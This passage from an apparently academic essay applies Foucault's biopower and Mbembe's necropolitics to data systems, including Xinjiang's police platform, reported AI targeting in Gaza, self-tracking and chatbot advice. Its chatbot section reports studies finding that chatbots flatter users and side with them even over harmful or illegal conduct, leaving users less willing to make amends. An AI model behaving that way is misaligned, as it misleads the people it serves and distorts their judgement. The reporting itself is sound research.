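Xinjiang is a region in north-western China where Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other mostly Muslim peoples make up more than half of the population. Its police run a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a copy of the app that officers use with it and published the results in 2019. Officers use the app to record details such as a person's height, blood type and car colour. It directs them to investigate people who use an unusual amount of electricity, stop using a smartphone, avoid their neighbours or often leave by the back door.

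According to a leaked police bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that November, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The government describes the camps as vocational schools that countered terrorism, and said in December 2019 that everyone had graduated.

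The authorities also collected biometric data on a scale that few states have attempted. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that officials were taking DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all residents aged 12 to 65. They gathered some of this data through a free medical examination programme called "Physicals for All", in which state media said 18.8 million people had taken part that year. The examinations could find illnesses that would otherwise go untreated. However, some people said that officials had pressed them to attend, and it is unclear whether people knew that the police would receive their DNA.

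Xinjiang's birth rate fell by almost half over the same years, from 15.88 per 1,000 people in 2017 to 8.14 in 2019, according to official statistics. The Associated Press reported in 2020 that officials had forced contraceptive devices, sterilisations and abortions on Uyghur women. It also examined a leaked list of 484 detainees from Karakax county, 149 of whom were in the camps for having too many children, the most common reason given. In 2022 the UN human rights office found credible indications of coercive birth control. China denies coercion and says it has applied the same family planning limits to every ethnic group since 2017, when it ended the looser limits for minorities.

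The police system, the DNA collection and the birth campaign targeted the same people. The camps connected these programs, because officials could send a person there for a flagged phone or a third child. These records do not show that the platform picked out women with too many children, and local officials kept birth records long before it existed.

This case fits Foucault's full account more closely than any other here. Officials made claims about life by describing religious extremism as an illness and the camps as a cure. They intervened in births, health and the movements of a whole population. They also sought subjectification by making detainees study, criticise themselves and renounce their former beliefs. The camps fit this third element less well, because Rabinow and Rose had in mind people who work on themselves for their own health. Foucault's account of racism adds what is missing,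 a division within the population and a belief that suppressing one part will protect the rest.

The technology was not especially advanced. Many of the app's triggers were simple rules that a clerk could have applied, such as flagging an unusually high electricity bill. Because the authorities could detain anyone the platform named, it could do great harm without being accurate.

### Targeting in Gaza

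Achille Mbembe set out his idea of necropolitics, the power to decide who lives and who dies, in a 2003 essay on war and occupation. He takes the colony and the slave plantation as the model of sovereignty, rather than the European state that Foucault studied. Plantation owners kept enslaved people alive because their labour had a price, but in a condition that Mbembe calls death-in-life. In the colony, rulers did not regard the inhabitants as legal equals, so the rules of war did not protect them and rulers could kill them without special justification.

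Mbembe thinks modern occupations combine discipline, biopolitics and necropolitics, and his main example is the Palestinian territories. He describes roads, settlements and checkpoints that split up the land, aircraft that watch it from above, and bulldozers that destroy houses and water supplies. In his account, the inhabitants live under constant threat, though not all of them are killed. He wrote this two decades before the war in Gaza that began when Hamas, the group that governed the territory, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people.

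The Israeli army has described some of its use of AI in Gaza. In November 2023 it said on its website that a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, helped it produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that year that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine now found 100 a day. In a lecture in February 2023, an officer from Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, explained how his team had used machine learning to look for members of Hamas. He stressed that people made the final decisions.

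The main dispute is over a system called Lavender. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. They said Lavender gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. Officers then often spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man. Another program alerted them when the target went home, where his family was likely to be with him.

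If the 90 per cent figure held for everybody on the list, about 3,700 of those marked were not militants. The officers also said that in the first weeks commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant, and more than 100 for a senior militant commander. That rule could lead to many more civilian deaths than the classifier's mistakes. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 had let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike.

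The army rejects most of the +972 account. It told journalists that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources. According to the army, analysts must examine each target independently, and officers weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike. It later acknowledged its rules had changed after the attack but said they complied with the law.

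The army's denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which its own officer described a system that did something very similar. But a lecture about earlier operations cannot confirm how officers used Lavender in this war. The reports of 20-second checks and 37,000 marked people come from anonymous officers, though several of them described the same practice. Nobody outside the army can test the 90 per cent figure or work out how many of the deaths would have happened without the software.

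As in the insurance example, the procedure consists of a profile, a score, a threshold and an action. One of the officers said that the number of targets depended on where the army set the bar for counting someone as a member of Hamas. Yet the case for biopower is weak. A militancy score is not a claim about the vital character of human beings, and a person who does not know his score cannot work on himself in response. The army acts to protect Israeli lives, but sovereigns also killed to defend their realms, so that aim alone does not make the killing biopower.

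Critics who prefer Foucault's account of racism point to Israeli officials who spoke of Palestinians in dehumanising terms, and to the UN commission of inquiry that concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide. Israel rejects that finding and says that it is fighting Hamas, not the Palestinian people. The use of a targeting system does not settle the question, because an army could use the same software in a lawful war or a genocidal one. Necropolitics fits the reported practice better than biopower does, especially the advance decision that a certain number of bystanders may die. But Mbembe's concept already described the occupation as a whole before Lavender existed. The software seems to have sped up targeting and supplied enough names to keep pace with the bombing.

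### Where each concept fits

The table classifies each case by how an authority uses the data, so records that one organisation collected for care can appear again under another heading. The verdicts on Xinjiang and Gaza depend on reported evidence, which the Chinese and Israeli governments dispute.

| Case | Data | Decision and people affected | Rabinow and Rose's elements | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
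| Swedish breast screening | X-rays | One reader or two, for women invited to screening | All three | Biopower |
| US care programmes | Insurance claims and costs | Who gets extra care among patients with complex illnesses | Truth claims and intervention | Biopower, with an unequal result |
| Flo's own service | Periods, symptoms, pregnancies | Predictions and advice for users | Truth claims and subjectification | Commerce, close to biopower |
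| Meta's use of Flo's data | Answers typed into the app | Advertising to users | None | Commerce |
| US abortion investigations | Messages, number plates, medical reports | Whom to investigate or charge | Intervention, in the name of unborn life | Sovereign power |
| ICE's use of Medicaid records | Addresses, immigration status | Whom to find and deport | None, though Medicaid itself has at least two | Sovereign power |
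| Xinjiang's police platform, DNA collection and birth campaign | Behaviour, biometrics, births | Whom to detain, and how many children families may have | All three, the last by force | Biopower joined to sovereign power through racism |
| Israeli targeting in Gaza | Intelligence on residents | Whom to kill, and how many bystanders may die | None clearly | Sovereign power, or necropolitics |

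## Whether the systems change how people understand themselves

Few of the patients, migrants and suspects in these cases ever saw their scores, so the scores can hardly have changed how they thought of themselves. Rabinow and Rose's definition of biopower requires subjectification, so they would hesitate to apply the term to many of these systems. Rouvroy and Berns say that algorithms bypass the self, while Koopman thinks data formats create informational persons. These claims are partly empirical, and researchers have begun to collect evidence on them.

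A change in behaviour does not show that a system has changed how people understand themselves. Suppose an insurer offers Ben, the member with the high risk score, £10 a month for walking 8,000 steps a day. He may simply walk for the money, or he may start judging his days by the count and call himself lazy at 6,000. The insurer would see the same steps either way. In *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler distinguishes self-knowledge, which is roughly factual information about oneself, from self-understanding, which covers how a person interprets those facts and her sense of who she is. The step count gives Ben self-knowledge in both cases, but his self-understanding changes only if he begins to see himself as lazy or fit.

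### Han and the optimised mind

In *Psychopolitics* (2017), the philosopher Byung-Chul Han argues that biopower is out of date because power now works on the mind. In his account, industrial capitalism needed disciplined bodies, while the neoliberal capitalism that replaced it treats every person as a small business and profits from people's ideas, feelings and communication. He writes that "physical discipline has given way to mental optimization" (quoted in Hong Kong Review of Books, 2018).

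Han thinks people willingly do this work on themselves. A factory worker in 1950 had a foreman to resent, but a consultant who gets up at five to meditate with an app, tracks her focus and posts about her progress has chosen all of it. *Psicopolitica. Caratteristiche e strategia* (2018) describes Han's subject as feeling free while she watches herself. If she burns out, she blames herself. Han thinks this makes rebellion very unlikely, since she can see nobody to rebel against.

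Han's theory departs less from Foucault's than he suggests. In Foucault's account, prisons and schools were always meant to change minds as well as bodies, and his 1979 lectures already describe the neoliberal "entrepreneur of the self". Caroline Alphin and François Debrix, in an abstract on Foucault News, argue that Han would do better to build on the continuities between his psychopolitics and Foucault's biopolitics. Popular self-optimisation tools support their argument, since most track the body by counting steps, calories, heartbeats or hours of sleep. Han also offers little evidence that people have changed in the way he describes. His theory fits some ambitious professionals well, but it is much harder to apply to the people on Chicago's list or in Medicaid's records, who were not optimising themselves.

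### Gamez on predictions nobody can interpret

Gamez also makes a claim about self-knowledge, separate from his case for continuity. He starts from Foucault's interest in the practices by which people tell, or are made to tell, the truth about themselves. Gamez argues that over the centuries people lost control over what those truths meant. Believers confessed to priests, who judged them, and later patients recounted their dreams to analysts, who interpreted them. Under liberalism, in his account, the market took over the role of interpreter.

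Machine learning, which Gamez sees as the market's successor, uses traces such as how long a cursor hovers over a word or how many steps someone takes before noon. The behaviour of a person's acquaintances can also help predict her own. Even the engineers may not understand the resulting profile, so someone who wants to know who she is must submit to a prediction she cannot interpret.

Gamez thinks this narrows the room for resistance. Christian confession and modern sexuality both concerned an inner truth that a person helped to produce, so she could dispute what it meant. A patient, for example, can tell her analyst that he has misread a dream. A prediction drawn from correlations doesn't need her agreement and gives her no interpretation to reject. It requires only that she keep behaving and leaving traces, whether or not she acts for reasons. Resisting also takes attention and self-understanding,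 which Gamez believes are in short supply.

The argument works only if profiles are opaque and people accept them as the truth about themselves. Gamez gives good reasons to believe that many profiles are opaque, but he mostly asserts that people accept them. The two claims are also hard to reconcile, because the opacity that makes a profile hard to resist also makes it unlikely to change how people understand themselves. A woman whom an advertiser has classed as likely to be pregnant learns nothing about herself if she never finds out. Companies that want users to see their profiles translate them into ordinary words. Spotify, as Osler notes, tells listeners that they have a "listening personality" such as the Connoisseur or the Time Traveller. Listeners can adopt such a label, but they can also laugh at it.

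### Reading Wikipedia after Snowden

Bentham's prison, where inmates learn to supervise themselves, offers a simpler account of how surveillance might change people. If data collection works the same way, we would expect people to become more careful when they find out about it.

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) treated the publicity around Snowden's NSA disclosures in June 2013 as a natural experiment. He totaled the monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terms the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He then fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after.

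Views of the 48 articles fell at once by more than 30 per cent. The article on Hamas distorted the figures, because many people read it during the Gaza wars of 2012 and 2014. Without it, the drop was just under 25 per cent, and the trend changed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. All of English Wikipedia lost about 15 per cent of its views that month, so surveillance can explain at most roughly 10 points of the fall. Penney also compared the 30 terrorism articles most likely to raise privacy worries with articles on domestic security agencies. After a statistical correction, views of the terrorism articles had fallen by 25 per cent. Views of the agency articles had fallen by 7 per cent, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

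The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the data covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain part of the long decline, though it should have affected the comparison articles too. Penney suggests that the effect may be permanent, but his data end 14 months after the disclosures.

The study is good evidence that people changed what they read, but page views don't measure how readers saw themselves. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He calls this noteworthy because it was higher than the answers to his other questions, but it is below the midpoint.

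Scholars disagree about what such avoidance means. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) attributes the Wikipedia drop to calculation, with people censoring themselves to avoid punishment when they notice more surveillance. On that view surveillance need not change the people themselves, who would go back to reading about dirty bombs if they thought nobody was watching. Penney has moved away from this explanation. According to Chen (2026, *Book review*), Penney argues in *Chilling Effects* (2025) that people mostly conform to what they think others expect, and that chilling effects are productive in Foucault's sense because they interfere with how people develop an identity. His theory would bring chilling effects much closer to subjectification, but the Wikipedia figures fit both explanations equally well.

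### People who tell all

Gamez doubts that data collection makes people behave like Bentham's prisoners. He admittedly relies on anecdote when he says that people disclose intimate and sometimes transgressive things online with little concern, but interviews with American women support him. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that participants often thought chatbots posed a greater privacy risk than search engines or period-tracking apps, yet shared sensitive details about their sexual and reproductive health because they wanted answers that fitted their own situation. Only two participants, both with technical backgrounds, worried about sharing sensitive details regardless of the subject. Their worry was reasonable because police can subpoena these conversations.

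These findings are compatible with Penney's, because a woman with an alarming symptom loses much more by keeping quiet than someone does by skipping an encyclopedia article. People who disclose freely may also still care about their privacy. In 2019 the communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow described "digital resignation", the condition of people who want to control their data but believe they can't. Resigned users disclose as freely as unconcerned ones, so researchers have to ask people what they think to tell them apart.

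### Trackers and the feeling of having slept badly

Wearable devices are a more promising place to look for subjectification, because they show people data about themselves. Ty Ferguson and colleagues, in a 2022 review of reviews in *The Lancet Digital Health* covering about 164,000 people, concluded that activity trackers add around 1,800 steps a day and reduce weight by about a kilogram. But in a trial that John Jakicic and colleagues published in 2016, 471 young adults followed a weight-loss programme, and after two years those given a wearable device had lost less weight on average (3.5 kg) than those without one (5.9 kg). These results concern behaviour and bodies, however, and don't show whether the devices change how people understand themselves.

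Osler is concerned with how the numbers affect people's ideas. She gives the example of someone who says he sleeps badly and is then asked what his Fitbit shows. Step counts come to stand for fitness largely because a device can count steps, and qualities that no device can measure, such as patience or kindness, may become less prominent in how people see themselves. She adds that when governments encourage people to track their health, people may come to treat it as their own responsibility and overlook the effects of poverty.

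In an experiment that supports that example, Dimitri Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) gave 63 people with insomnia false reports of how they had slept, supposedly from a wrist monitor. Those randomly assigned to be told they had slept badly were more tired and in a lower mood during the day than those told they had slept well. In 2017 the psychologist Kelly Baron and colleagues described three patients who had sought treatment because of their sleep trackers' readings. One still trusted her tracker after a laboratory test showed that she slept deeply.

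Here a number changed how people understood their own condition, which none of the step-count trials could show. The case closely resembles biopower, because a wearer goes to a clinic or changes her bedtime in response to what a device reports about her body. But the experiment measured feelings over a short period, and three patients can't show how common the pattern is. Self-tracking is also older than the devices. In a 2012 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, 69 per cent tracked weight, diet, exercise or a symptom, for themselves or someone else, about half of them in their heads. Forty-six per cent of the trackers said that it had changed their overall approach to health.

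### Taking advice from a chatbot

Hidden political persuasion failed in the experiment by Velez and colleagues largely because the subject seldom came up, but users raise personal problems themselves. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people representative of the UK population. Participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers or relationships, and 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the figure was 60 per cent for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, and the researchers followed up after two weeks. Participants' well-being did not improve.

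These are self-reports, and people may exaggerate how well they follow advice. They also do not take it blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few participants adopted moral advice that the chatbot had justified badly. Gamez fears that people will lose this ability to weigh the reasons for a recommendation.

Research on flattery bears more directly on self-understanding. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that chatbots tend to side with their users, even when the users describe harmful or illegal behaviour, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). In their experiments, discussing a quarrel with a flattering chatbot changed how people interpreted their own conduct. They became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to make amends. Warnings don't seem to prevent this. In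 *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people who had been through a similar dispute talked to a chatbot under a permanent warning banner. The labels changed what they thought of the chatbot but not how much it swayed them. Developers have more control. According to Stanford (2026), Cheng's team could reduce the flattery by modifying the models, and even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

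Longer relationships with chatbots may have deeper effects, but the evidence is thinner. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examines accounts of teenagers who treated chatbot characters as partners, parents or listeners. Role-play affected how some of them understood themselves, and some users had trouble recalling whether a remembered exchange had been with a chatbot or a person. These accounts don't show how common such effects are. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbot characters, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Using chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. The survey didn't measure self-understanding, and the loss of 63 per cent of participants before the second round leaves some doubt about the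 results, even after a careful statistical correction.

As with political persuasion, none of this depends much on a stored profile, because a chatbot can flatter users using only what they have just told it.

### AI resignation

*When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find a new kind of subject. It uses the term "AI resignation" for young people's sense that AI is inevitable and that they have little power over the future. Following Foucault's late work, it treats this resignation as a relation to oneself that technology and public talk about technology produce together, rather than as a private psychological state. The idea came out of more than 20 workshops with pupils aged 15 to 18 in German schools, which Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2025) describe.

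They find pupils pulled in opposite directions in four ways.

- **Enjoyment and dependence.** Pupils like TikTok and ChatGPT but feel unable to leave. One had noticed that he was never bored any more, because he always reached for his phone.
- **Easy answers and doubts about learning.** "I think we're all just getting dumber," said one pupil about using ChatGPT for schoolwork.
- **Self-control and failure.** Pupils set limits on their screen time, then switched the limits off and blamed their own weakness rather than the design of the apps.
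- **Ambition and a closed future.** An 11th-grader who had always wanted to be an architect was no longer sure, because AI would probably be able to do the job soon.

All four concern self-understanding, and pupils who blame themselves for their screen time match Han's account of self-blame well. The evidence has obvious weaknesses, though. The workshops covered topics such as data protection and stories about AI, so the pupils were discussing AI's power with adults who had raised the subject. The researchers had no comparison group. They also cite surveys in which young Germans are more politically engaged than earlier generations, which fits poorly with general resignation.

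These influences also have different causes. The would-be architect is responding to forecasts about the labour market, and would feel the same if no company held any data about him. Pupils who worried about their online past described their digital traces as lasting records that might damage their prospects, and Siebold and colleagues think this makes it plausible for them to curate what they post. Their situation is much closer to the watched prisoner's than one would expect from Gamez's anecdote.

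Siebold and colleagues add that resignation serves the companies, because when people keep using systems they distrust, claims that AI is inevitable look true, which weakens demands for regulation. This is plausible, but the workshops can't test it.

### Turning the power around

Foucault expected people to resist biopower in its own terms. In the first volume of the *History of Sexuality*, he observed that once governments began to manage people's lives, their opponents began to claim a right to life, health, happiness and their own bodies. He also described how nineteenth-century psychiatrists defined homosexuals as a type of person, which made homosexuality easier to control, but the people they had classified then used the same medical vocabulary to demand acceptance.

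Resistance of this kind needs a category that people know about, and some data systems supply one. Osler notes that women with endometriosis, a painful disease that doctors often miss, have used symptom-tracking apps to gather evidence that helped them get a diagnosis. They used a technique for monitoring bodies to claim care. Flo's users won their case against Meta by insisting on a say over what happened to facts about their own cycles. The Black patients whom American hospital software ranked too low could not have resisted in this way until researchers with access to the hospital's records found the bias. Gamez is therefore right that hidden predictions leave less room for resistance, though a court order or an audit can restore some of it.

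Some scholars hope to prepare people for this in school. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, compared four frameworks for teaching about AI, including those from UNESCO and the US Department of Labor, and found that all four train careful consumers. Lund and Teel would also teach students to question how a system produces its answers and to take part in deciding how institutions govern it. Siebold and colleagues want schools to give pupils time to discuss their helplessness together, so that a pupil who keeps switching off her screen-time limit can find out that her classmates do the same. They do not report a trial of the idea.
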